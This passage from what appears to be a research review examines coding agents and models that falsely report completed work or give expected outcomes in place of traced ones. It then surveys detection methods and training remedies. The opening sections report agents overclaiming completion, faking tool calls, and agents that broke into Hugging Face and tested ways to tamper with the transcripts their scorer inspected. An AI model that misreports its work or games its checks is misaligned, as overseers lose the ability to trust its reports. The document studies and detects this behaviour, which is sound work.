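Errors in these reports tend to overstate what the agent did. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the agents claimed completion in all nine unsupported final reports. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which they admitted partial work or failure. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found more cheating on its hardest tasks.

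Annotators' labels could create such a reward. If the labels from Gurram's annotators had been used for training, they would have rewarded eight invented results and penalised four honest refusals. Automatic judges can have the same weakness. Yang, He and colleagues mention a model that was trained to predict the output of tools and learned to add assurances of success. Its scores from the judges rose, but its predictions were no more accurate.

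According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were still misleading. The training may have been too narrow, or rewards may not be the main cause of the false claims.

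The reward could also have this effect even if no grader was fooled. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would not have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to finish it. The difference would appear only later, on tasks long enough that finishing them takes a lot of work.

An agent might falsely report success because it is describing how the task would be expected to go, or because training rewarded it for seeming finished. Both explanations predict false claims of success, so finding such claims doesn't show which is right. Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning could, but these studies tested only fully trained models.

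Agents might instead lose track of what they have done. If so, we would expect them to sometimes deny work they did or report a success as a failure. In *AgentSWE*, for example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed one of them scoring 36 and 22. But the same report left out four tasks that had got worse. Errors that go against the agent's own interest seem to be rare.

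Forgetting is also a poor explanation for most of the results in OverclaimBench. All the files would have fitted into each proprietary model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and four of the five collections filled at most 27% of the smallest window. Agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had seen nearly all of it. Overlooking the last few files hardly explains why an agent that had seen so little would claim to have finished.

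In some settings, though, the model lacks the information it needs to report its steps accurately. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that o3 no longer had access to its earlier reasoning when a user asked a follow-up question, so it had to answer questions about how it had found a number without any record of finding it. An agent that relies on subagents may also see only their summaries.

The remaining explanation is deliberate deception, in which an agent states something other than what it believes. Ren and colleagues found that most leading models of early 2025 often lied under pressure, and that larger models were no more honest. In its September card, Anthropic likewise describes its model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. But the prompts in OverclaimBench applied no pressure, and neither the tool-failure study nor the review of coding reports tested what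 the agents believed.

Clearer evidence of deception comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected the scoring system to inspect their transcripts and tested ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. This is hard to explain as a habit of completing familiar text. However, Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1.

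A follow-up question could help to tell an ordinary overclaim from a lie. Right after an agent falsely reports a complete review, one could ask it to list the files it opened, in a way that gives it no reason to defend the report. An agent that had lost track would also get the list wrong. A correct list would show that the agent had the information when it made the claim, although it might still have written the usual closing line without consulting that information. Smyth and colleagues chose not to question their agents afterwards because this could have revealed that the task was a test.

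## How to detect an account that was not worked out

A single answer rarely shows whether a model followed the steps. To find out, one can change the names in a program and ask again, compare the steps the model wrote out with a real run of the program, or compare an agent's report with the record of its tool calls.

### The paired test

The paired test measures how often a model's mistakes equal the expected outcome, and whether the names in the program are responsible.

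1. Collect programs whose actual outcome differs from the expected one. Run each program to get the actual outcome and a correct version of it to get the expected one. Leave out programs that can only return true or false, because every wrong answer would match.
2. Copy each program and replace its names with neutral ones such as func0 and var0. Run the copy to check that the result is still the same.
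3. Ask the model for the output of both versions, in separate conversations.
4. Sort the wrong answers into those that equal the expected outcome and those that don't.
5. For each version, divide the number of matching answers by the number of wrong ones.

Gu, Li and colleagues compared wrong answers with a correct program's output in their experiment with counterfeit programs, but they didn't repeat it with neutral names.

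Here is an invented example with 200 programs.

| | Original names | Neutral names |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 120 | 130 |
| Wrong answers that equal the expected outcome | 52 | 20 |
| Other wrong answers | 28 | 50 |
| Matching share of wrong answers | 52 of 80 (65%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

Replacing the names with neutral ones raises accuracy only from 60% to 65%, because it removes 32 expected-outcome errors but adds 22 other mistakes. The matching share shows the effect more clearly, falling by more than half. If names had no effect and the answers were independent, a drop this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

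The matching share can also mislead, because it rises when a model makes fewer errors of other kinds. If the model had given 20 expected results and only 11 other wrong answers with the original names, the share would still be 65%, but the model would have made no more expected-outcome errors than with neutral names. A tester should therefore also report the matches as a share of all answers, which here is 26% with the original names and 10% with neutral names.

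The test works only if someone can state the expected outcome in advance. In everyday use, there is often no correct version of a program to run.

### The same measure on pictures and mathematics

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, applied this measure to models that read images. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with one ordinary picture and one showing an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. They kept most of the numbers small so that counting would be easy. People answered correctly on 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% to 49.5%, and 77% of their wrong answers on the altered pictures gave the usual number.

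The models chose from four options, so about a third of random mistakes would have been the usual number. When they wrote their own answers, 46.8% were right and 39.3% gave the usual number, so the usual number still made up about 74% of the mistakes.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the ordinary pictures right but only 47.5% of the altered ones, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B. A test with only ordinary pictures would have ranked Sonnet 5 first.

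A neutral name doesn't remove everything that can create an expectation. When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the question, the results hardly changed, because the models could still recognise the parrot. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted reduced the share of usual answers by 4.8 points. Code also has a recognisable form, so the shape of the loop could explain some of the 20 matches under neutral names in the invented example.

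The measure can also be low. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered mathematics problems and found that giving the original problem's answer accounted for less than 10% of most models' mistakes. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems, so that a question about the total cost of four tickets might become a question about the price of one. Models repeated the original answer 0.2% to 5.7% of the time, depending on the set of problems. These are percentages of all answers, so they aren't comparable with the 77% above.

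In one reversed problem, a model correctly calculated the answer as −1. It then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, the answer to the original problem.

Zhao and colleagues also show why it helps to compare the two versions problem by problem. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.0% on both the original and reversed versions of one problem set, but the stable average hid many changes. The Qwen models failed some reversed problems whose originals they had solved, and solved others whose originals they had failed.

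### Finding the cause of one mistake

A paired test can also explain a single mistake if the tester repeats the question often enough. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Would this change your answer?* for mistakes a model made on ordinary user requests. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with this function.

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
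}
```

randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that it returns values from 2 to 9. Math.random gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The code multiplies that number by 10 and rounds down, which gives 0 to 9, and then adds 2. The names "max" and "min" suggest limits, but the code uses them as a multiplier and an offset.

Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs. With the parameters renamed a and b, it did so in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Since the arithmetic was the same each time, the names must have caused most of the mistakes.

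Karvonen and colleagues automated the procedure. One model looks for unexpected behaviour in 30 responses to each prompt, then tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. Another model judges whether the results support the explanation. The researchers counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the rate moved by 15 points or less. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

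Tools that describe a model's internal activity did not replace these experiments. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular edit would change another model's behaviour. Three such tools did not improve its predictions.

Replacing a name with a neutral one shows whether the original name affected the model's answer, and a misleading replacement also shows whether the answer changes to fit the new name. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, took misleading names from an unrelated program and matched them to the original names by type and order of appearance. They renamed only what the code defined and checked that its structure was otherwise unchanged. The models' descriptions of the code often shifted towards the program that the names came from.

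As a control, Shen and colleagues asked models for the type of a value, such as number or text, when nearby code made the type clear. Names affected these answers less. The larger models they tested, including GPT-4o-mini, were from 2024. The researchers chose the unrelated programs at random, so some may have resembled the originals by chance.

### Checking the working as well as the answer

If a model writes out its working, a reader can check whether the values are consistent with each other. The table shows invented traces of the average function on [6, 2, 4]. In the corrected version, the loop starts at 0.

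| Version | Total after each pass | Answer | Do the values fit together? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 2, 6 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Faulty | 2, 6 | 4.0 | No, 6 / 3 is 2 | No |
| Faulty | 6, 8, 12 | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| Corrected | 6, 8, 11 | 4.0 | No, 11 / 3 is not 4 | Yes |

The last row shows a right answer that can't have come from the written steps, though a test that marks only answers would accept it. The third row shows the main weakness of checking whether values fit together. Every line follows from the one before, so the check finds no error, even though the model traced the loop it expected instead of the actual one.

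*Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, turns this idea into a task called CES, in which a model predicts the values of variables as a program runs. The simulation counts as coherent if it follows the common-sense logic of execution, even if the values are wrong. This check can rule out right answers that the model reached by a shortcut, made up, or remembered from training.

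Across 16 models, 81.42% of the simulations of HumanEval programs were coherent, but only 46.92% of the coherent ones (about 38% of all simulations) led to the right output. Coherence alone was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were among the models with the most incoherent simulations, mostly because they took shortcuts based on natural language.

CES also compares a model's results on different inputs to the same program. A model that really follows the code should do about equally well on inputs that take the same path through the program's branches and loops. CES rated consistency as random in 48.87% of cases and weak in 45.37%, which leaves less than 6% strong. Inconsistency alone doesn't show wishful thinking, because arbitrary slips would also cause it.

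The study compared these results with how well models found and repaired bugs. When doing so, the models seemed to reason little about execution and to succeed mostly by recognising patterns, by using language shortcuts, or possibly because they had seen the bugs in training. Fixing a bug is therefore weak evidence that a model traced the program.

Catching a trace like the third row requires running the program and comparing each value in the trace with the real one. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) was an early attempt to test models on what happens during a run as well as on the output. Abdollahi and colleagues went further and looked for the first statement where a model's reasoning departed from the real run. In just over half of the failures, it was a basic statement, such as an assignment or a sum. In about a tenth, it was a print statement, where the model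 only had to report the result.

They then labelled the main reason for each failure. The table gives the share of each reason for 1,400 failures by four reasoning models from 2025, on ordinary and extreme inputs.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 48% | Gemini took minus infinity plus infinity to be 0 |
| Indexing | 9% | Claude ran through a loop that should have stopped at once |
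| Misreported output | 8% | Gemini worked out a string correctly, then swapped its last letters |
| Skipped statements | 8% | Gemini left out updates inside a loop |
| Missing verification | 7% | Claude treated 2,639 as prime without checking |
| Misread input | 7% | A model misjudges the length of the input |
| Control flow | 6% | Gemini judged a false condition to be true |
| Built-in functions | 4% | Claude could not work out an MD5 hash |
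| Hallucination | 2% | Claude made up large numbers instead of calculating them |

These categories describe how a mistake arose, and any of them could contain expected-outcome errors. The loop in the indexing example was `range(-11, 0, -1)`, which tells Python to count down from −11 until it reaches 0. Since 0 is above −11, the loop never runs. Claude listed the values from −11 up to −1, which is what most people would expect a loop between these numbers to produce. But the programs were all correct solutions, so the study can't show how many of the final answers came from expectation.

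Abdollahi and colleagues examined only cases where the final output was wrong or the model failed to recognise an invalid input. Their shares therefore exclude faulty working that happened to reach the right answer, as in the last row of the invented traces.

For larger programs, it helps to count missing and extra items separately, because Taherkhani and colleagues found that models made both kinds of mistake on whole Python projects. Models were especially likely to stop too early where Python runs code that the program doesn't call directly. Only 7% of failures were formatting errors or minor inaccuracies.

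### Checking an agent's report against its record

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, introduced a language for writing rules that a program can check against an agent's record. A rule might require every search to be followed by a citation:

```
G (search → F cite)
```

G means the rule applies at every point in the record, and F means the citation must come at some later point. Each rule has a weight, and the agent's score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. If the total weight is 46.5, breaking one rule of weight 4 gives a score of 0.91.

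A right answer is poor evidence that an agent followed the procedure. On tasks with simple arithmetic tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its tool calls. Qwen3-Next-80B passed 68.6% of those checks but was right only 43.3% of the time. Some violations may be harmless, though, because agents sometimes made calls together when they were supposed to make them one after another.

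The grounding rule tests whether an agent read what it writes about:

```
for every e in ent(answer):  e must be in out(record)
```

Here `ent` picks out the file paths, function names and other identifiers in the answer, except for about 60 common ones. The set `out` contains those that appeared in files the agent opened. A name that the agent saw only in a list of files doesn't count. Like the file check in OverclaimBench, the rule can be applied without judging whether the answer sounds right.

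In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to find where the Python library matplotlib defines the function `print_progress`. It listed the contents of three folders, opened no files, and answered `lib/matplotlib/__init__.py`. That is a plausible location, but the function was in `ci/schemas/vendor_schemas.py`, in a folder the agent had never looked at. The answer failed the grounding rule because the agent had read no file that supported it.

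Elkoussy and Perez asked 160 such questions about 16 Python projects. The table shows the results for agents prompted to read the code and not rely on memory. "Supported" means the answer passed the grounding rule.

| Model | Right, supported | Right, unsupported | Wrong, supported | Wrong, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
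| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |

The two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their right answers passed. They may often have relied on memory, but the rule is also very strict. In another run, Qwen3.5-397B read one long file in several parts and opened three more. Its answer failed because 23 of the 76 names in it did not appear in what the model had read. The prompt had asked for a thorough answer with specific files and classes, which makes such a failure more likely. Reporting the share of supported names, here 70%, would distinguish this answer from one with no support at all.

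A wrong answer can also pass the rule, as more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's did. If the agent had opened `lib/matplotlib/__init__.py` before naming it, its answer would have passed even though the function is elsewhere. Gurram's validator can catch such mistakes because it works out what the tools should have returned. The grounding rule uses only the record, so it works when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't check whether the agent read the right file.

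Refusals also pass, because an answer without names contains nothing to check. Elkoussy and Perez also tried a stricter prompt that told agents to refuse if they couldn't find the answer in the files they had read. More answers passed, but 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's passing answers were refusals, so a tester should count refusals separately.

### When another model is the judge

A language model can judge claims that a simple program can't check, but it may share the expectations of the model it is judging. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang) describes how models that check code by imagining its execution can invent a trace in which the code works and confidently approve a faulty program. A judge like this could accept 4.0 for the faulty average function for the same reason the first model gave that answer.

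Elkoussy and Perez compared the grounding rule with a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was given the question, the record and the answer. The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of runs, but mostly because both rejected the great majority of answers. Their agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge was stricter in this case, accepting 6.4% of answers as supported, compared with 20.9% for the rule.

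A second version of the judge saw only the question and the answer, and had to classify the answer as right or wrong. It could check the answer only against its prior knowledge or expectations of the project. Of the Qwen3.5-9B answers it classified as right, 11.5% were right (its precision). Elkoussy and Perez explain that the judge could not detect this model's confident mistakes.

A tester can also use the paired test on judges. The tester shows the judge wrong answers that match the expected outcome, mixed with wrong answers that don't, and compares how many of each the judge accepts.

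## Teaching models to follow what actually happens

Remedies for expected-outcome errors range from an extra sentence in a prompt to retraining a model on millions of recorded program runs.

### Prompts that demand every step

*What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) credits Nye and colleagues with an early version of this remedy. In 2021 Nye and colleagues showed that a model predicts a Python function's output better if it first writes a "scratchpad" of the variables' values after every line. They also trained models to write the scratchpad, so the gain didn't come only from asking for it. The scratchpad had to fit into 512 tokens, which ruled out long runs.

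La Malfa and colleagues later tried prompting instead of training. Their prompt, Chain of Simulation, tells a model to simulate each instruction in turn and write out the trace. It improved GPT-4's accuracy on programs without loops, including those in which only some lines affected the variable in question, but made GPT-4 worse on deeply nested loops. Llama 3 70B's scores on the programs without loops stayed level or fell slightly. Llama 3 was already better than GPT-4 at simulating code without loops, so it may have had less room to improve.

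A prompt can't supply a skill that the model lacks. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a program and the values of its variables at one moment, and asked it for the program state one line later. The model picked the right next line 53.8% of the time, but got the whole state right only 10.6% of the time. At that rate, it would have almost no chance of tracing a ten-line run correctly.

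A model can also write steps that show what a program is expected to do instead of what it actually does, so prompts of this kind should help most against lazy execution by models that could trace the code.

### Running the code

A model that runs the faulty `average` function gets the actual outcome and doesn't have to guess. But this helps only if the run happens, and in Gurram's harness a model could write both a tool request and an invented result before any tool ran. The model also has to read the result and recognise a failed run, which is why it helped to make Gemini state whether a tool had succeeded before answering.

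Even a real result shows only how the function behaves on one input. The faulty function returns 2.0 on [0, 2, 4], and so would a correct one, because the skipped item is 0. A model that concludes from this run that the function works is still guessing.

In one example from *CWM*, Meta's model wrote a solution to a contest problem and predicted its output for several short strings before running it and comparing the results. Meta's researchers had not trained the model to do this. Predicting first is useful because a wrong expectation then shows up as a mismatch with the actual output.

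Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, measured how much seeing real results helps. They trained a version of Meta's model to write a program, look at its output on the problem's one to four example tests, and then submit or revise it, up to nine times. It solved 65.3% of one set of contest problems and 63.8% of another, compared with 60.8% and 61.0% for a version trained to answer in one go. The two versions also differed in training, so the real results may not account for the whole gain.

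Running code is sometimes impractical. The code may be incomplete or need software that isn't installed, or it may take too long, as with the machine-learning tasks Maimon and colleagues cite, which take up to nine hours to run. For such cases, researchers have tried to train models to predict more reliably what code will do when it runs.

### Training on execution traces

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues built their training data from about 300,000 Python functions. They generated an average of six inputs for each function, some with a language model and some with a program that varies inputs at random. They ran the functions on these inputs and recorded the variables during each run. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3.1 8B on these records.

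They compared several ways of writing a trace. The second column of the table shows each one for the first pass of the faulty `average` loop, just after `total` becomes 2. The other columns give the fine-tuned models' accuracy on CRUXEval and on two functions with long runs. One is the Collatz function, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. The other is a binary counter. Both had the uninformative name `f`.

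| Training | What the model writes at this step | CRUXEval | Collatz | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | nothing | 49.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Full scratchpad | all variables: xs = [6, 2, 4], total = 2, i = 1 | 78.7% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Compact scratchpad | only the change: total = 2 | 79.7% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Dynamic scratchpad | all variables and the loop count, replacing the previous state | 73.3% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
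| Dynamic scratchpad with jumps | the same, but for a state up to 10 lines ahead | 60.8% | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

Without fine-tuning, Llama scored 37.8% on CRUXEval. Training on outputs alone raised its score by 11.5 points, while training on traces roughly doubled the original score. Many of the remaining mistakes involved finding a particular character in a string, which is hard for a model that reads text in tokens of several letters.

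The dynamic scratchpad did best on long runs because it gives the model only the current state instead of a growing history. On the binary counter, the model once predicted 14,055 states in a row correctly. A model with a 0.01% chance of error at each step would manage that only about a quarter of the time. But a four-bit counter has only 16 combinations of bits, so many of its steps resemble earlier ones. Jumping ahead saved steps but succeeded on only one of the counter runs.

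These gains barely carried over to writing code. When compact traces made up 10% of a model's fine-tuning data, its score on HumanEval's programming tasks rose from 56.7% to 58.5%.

Meta's model learned from far more traces. Each trace starts with a program, then alternates between the local variables, omitting unchanged values, and the next line to run. Most of the traces come from ordinary functions and the tests of software projects. Others come from model-written solutions to contest problems. The researchers chose these solutions to balance correct and incorrect programs. After they removed very long runs, 70,000 of these solution traces remained.

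The incorrect solutions matter most here because they give the model examples of runs that don't end in the expected result. Working functions usually do produce the expected result, so a model could learn to write plausible traces of them without learning to trace code that does something unexpected. Incorrect solutions are a tiny part of the data, though some ordinary functions also behave unexpectedly on automatically generated inputs.

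Meta's researchers measured the effect of the traces by comparing models with 8 billion parameters that differed only in their training data. Adding traces raised accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues to resolve in Python projects, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding recordings of agents working on software then raised it to 22.1%. Resolving an issue also involves finding the right file and using tools, so better predictions of short functions may make little difference.

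The finished 32-billion-parameter model did better on CRUXEval when it reasoned freely (94.3%) than when it wrote a full trace in Meta's format (87.7%), although free reasoning took more than twice as many tokens. Training on traces also gave it no clear advantage in judging whether a program ever stops. It scored about 94% on that task with reasoning, the same as Qwen3-32B, and 37% without it, which is worse than always answering that the program stops.

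### Traces rewritten as prose

Maimon and colleagues turned traces into plain English, which is closer to the reasoning that models already write and can sum up a repetitive loop in a sentence. They recorded runs of about 30 million ordinary functions and 35,000 contest solutions, and had Qwen3-32B explain each run step by step and state the final output. They discarded explanations that stated the wrong output, which left about 80 million for ordinary functions and 115,000 for contest solutions.

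The researchers warned Qwen that bugs might make the code do something other than what its names suggest. They also told it to follow the trace even if the function was incorrect, and not to suggest fixes. They evidently worried that Qwen might describe the intended behaviour even though it had the true values. They don't report how often it did so without the warning.

Checking only the final output misses some false steps. One published explanation includes a passing claim that a value in a list was updated by adding 1, but every value in the list stays at 1. The final output was right, so the explanation stayed in the data.

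Fine-tuning on these explanations raised the CRUXEval score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 48.5% to 75.5%, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model from 37.5% to 68.0%. The researchers then added a verifiable reward. The model received a program and an input, reasoned about them and predicted the output. The reward was +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one.

After this second stage, the 7-billion model correctly predicted 79.7% and 77.3% of outputs on two sets of contest programs. A model trained with the same rewards but without the explanations reached 75.7% and 71.8%. The explanations helped the smaller model more, adding 9.3 and 13.5 points.

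### Using predictions to check one's own code

A model that can predict outputs can check its own programs without running them. Maimon and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a problem, predict what each would print on the example tests, and submit the one it predicted would pass the most tests. This raised the share of solved problems by up to 5.5 percentage points.

They also let a model revise a single solution. The prompt for predicting an output contains only the program and the test input. The problem statement and the correct output appear in a separate prompt, where the model decides whether to submit or revise. If the model could see the correct output during the simulation, it could simply arrive at that output, as Claude did when a user suggested the result of a calculation.

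In one example, the model wrote a program to decide whether someone could produce one string by typing another and pressing Backspace instead of some of the letters. Backspace does nothing on an empty line, but the program did not account for this. The correct answers to the four test cases were yes, no, no and yes. The model accurately predicted that its program would print "no" four times. It then compared this with the correct answers, found the missing case and fixed the program.

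With predicted outputs, the model solved 63.2% of the problems in one set and 62.3% in the other. The improvement was about half as large as with real outputs. The procedure needs a model that has learned to predict outputs. When Maimon and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-32B without further training, the model's score fell by 10.6 points on one set and 20.1 on the other. The untrained models they examined predicted the outputs poorly and did not use the feedback.

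### Could these rewards still teach guessing?

The programs in the reward stage were all correct solutions, so each one printed the output its problem called for. A model could have earned full reward by recognising the problem and ignoring the details of the code.

By the earlier calculation, with a 1% chance of error at each step, tracing is at least as accurate as guessing for runs of up to five steps if 95% of programs work, and up to 68 steps if half do. If all programs work, as in this training, tracing is never more accurate than a perfect guess.

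For evaluation, Maimon and colleagues used model-written solutions and kept the incorrect ones. This is a fairer test, but they report one score for all programs, so a model could do well on the correct ones and still misread many of the incorrect ones.

Other figures in the paper make it unlikely that Meta's model was simply giving the output a correct program would produce. After training on output prediction, the model correctly predicted 86.1% of the outputs of programs written by Qwen3-32B. Only 56.3% of Qwen's programs passed the example tests in one problem set, and 72.3% in the other. A model that always gave the correct program's output would score somewhat above those pass rates, because a faulty program can still pass some of its tests, but would be unlikely to reach 86.1%.

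The gains from self-checking are stronger evidence. A model that treated every program as correct would predict that all its solutions pass. The solutions would then tie, so the procedure would choose one at random and the results would not improve. The model must therefore have correctly predicted at least some of its failures.

On one set of problems, about a third of the model's first solutions failed the example tests, and only about half of those passed after it revised them. In the rest, the model may have mistaken a faulty program for a working one, or found the fault but failed to fix it.

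So the evaluation shows that the model did more than guess, but not how often it still gave the expected result for a faulty program. Counting those errors separately would show this. Including incorrect solutions in the reward data would remove the advantage of guessing.

### Debuggers and everyday problems

Programmers rarely follow every line of a run. They use a debugger, which pauses a program at chosen points and shows the values of its variables. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* trains models to predict what a debugger would show. Given a program, its current state and a command, such as "go to the next line", "skip over this function call" or "continue until this line", the model predicts the new state.

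Meta's 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned in this way, correctly predicted 83.2% of CRUXEval outputs when it jumped straight to the line that returns the result. It scored 77.9% when the command didn't name that line. Before this training, it scored 58.1% when it predicted the result in a single step. A model can therefore learn to skip steps and still be right fairly often, at least on short functions.

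The model usually predicted correctly which line would come next, and most of its mistakes were in the values of variables. Accuracy fell as the jumps became longer, so a user could ask for intermediate states where a mistake seems likely, instead of one long jump. The model can also work backwards from a result to an input that might have produced it. The researchers have not yet tested whether any of this helps to repair programs.

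*The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao et al., 2026) uses recorded program states to teach reasoning outside programming. Its method, MIMIC, takes a contest problem with an accepted solution and rewrites the problem as an everyday story with no signs of programming. It then runs the solution with extra commands that record intermediate values, and a model writes a line of reasoning tied to those values.

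The problems were reworded to stop models from recalling familiar solutions. In a preliminary test, a model tried to write code for 38.7% of the original problems but only 0.7% of the reworded ones. Its accuracy was 23.8% on the originals and 42.2% on the reworded versions. Some of this difference may be because the reworded problems were easier to understand.

Training on the rewritten problems with a reward for correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's CRUXEval score from 70.6% to 76.3%. Adding a reward for correct intermediate values raised its general reasoning average from 63.8% to 65.2%, but its CRUXEval score barely changed, at 76.2%. The data contained only accepted solutions, so the training doesn't specifically teach a model to follow a program that fails to do its job.

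### Does training on faulty code make models invent faults?

Training on correct programs may teach a model to trust code too much, and training only on faulty ones could have the opposite effect. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in models trained to repair programs. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on 5,274 Python programs, each with one faulty line. The reward depended only on whether the repaired program passed its unit tests (small automatic checks). Because every program had a bug, the models were never penalized for assuming there was one.

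The researchers then gave the models 1,512 correct programs to debug. Their standard prompt wrongly labelled the code as buggy, so a model that changed it might just have been following instructions. In a second test, they asked the models to check for bugs first and leave the code unchanged if they found none. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model left unchanged.

| Model and prompt | Before training | Unit-test reward | PreciseCoder |
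|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, told the code is buggy | 30.6% | 19.3% | 48.0% |
| 4B, asked to check first | 68.3% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| 9B, told the code is buggy | 36.6% | 30.7% | 51.6% |
| 9B, asked to check first | 71.0% | 51.5% | 73.7% |
| 27B, told the code is buggy | 31.1% | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| 27B, asked to check first | 75.5% | 67.9% | 80.4% |

The prompt made the largest difference, but the unit-test reward made all three models more likely to change correct code under either prompt. Most of these changes were harmless. With the standard prompt, the models broke slightly fewer correct programs after unit-test training than before it. Larger current models also change correct code when told that it is buggy. GPT-5.6 Sol left only 48.0% of the programs unchanged.

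The last column shows PreciseCoder, Zhan and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the unit-test reward but bases a third of the total on the edits themselves. That third rewards a model for fixing the faulty lines and penalises unnecessary changes, which the researchers identify by running the tests on parts of each edit. The 4-billion-parameter model repaired about 55% of faulty programs with either reward, but PreciseCoder reduced the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.0.

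The models left more correct programs unchanged even though this training included none, but they didn't necessarily recognise the code as correct. With the standard prompt, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model used up its entire reasoning allowance on 99% of the correct programs. It left 52% of those unchanged, compared with 14% of the few on which it stopped sooner. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the model repeatedly proposing possible bugs and rejecting them. When it stopped early, it had usually settled on a bug that didn't exist.

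Including correct programs in training worked better for teaching models to leave them unchanged. Zhan and colleagues added 1,055 correct programs to the unit-test training and rewarded the model for not changing them. The 4-billion-parameter model then left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged under the standard prompt, but it repaired 50.6% of faulty programs instead of 55.1%.

Repair training can also affect how well a model predicts what code does. The 4-billion-parameter model's CRUXEval score fell from 85.9% to 64.6% after training with the unit-test reward alone, but rose to 90.5% after training with PreciseCoder instead. The 9-billion-parameter model improved slightly with either reward, so the drop may be specific to the smaller model or to that training run.

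Rewarding a model for predicting exact outputs should be less likely to make it invent faults, as long as the training programs include both correct and faulty ones. The model would lose the reward if it answered 4.0 for the faulty `average` function or 2.0 for the corrected one. Unit tests alone don't penalise a needless change that leaves a program working. Zhan and colleagues trained models to repair code, not to predict its output, so they did not test whether predicting the outputs of both kinds of program would prevent both mistakes.
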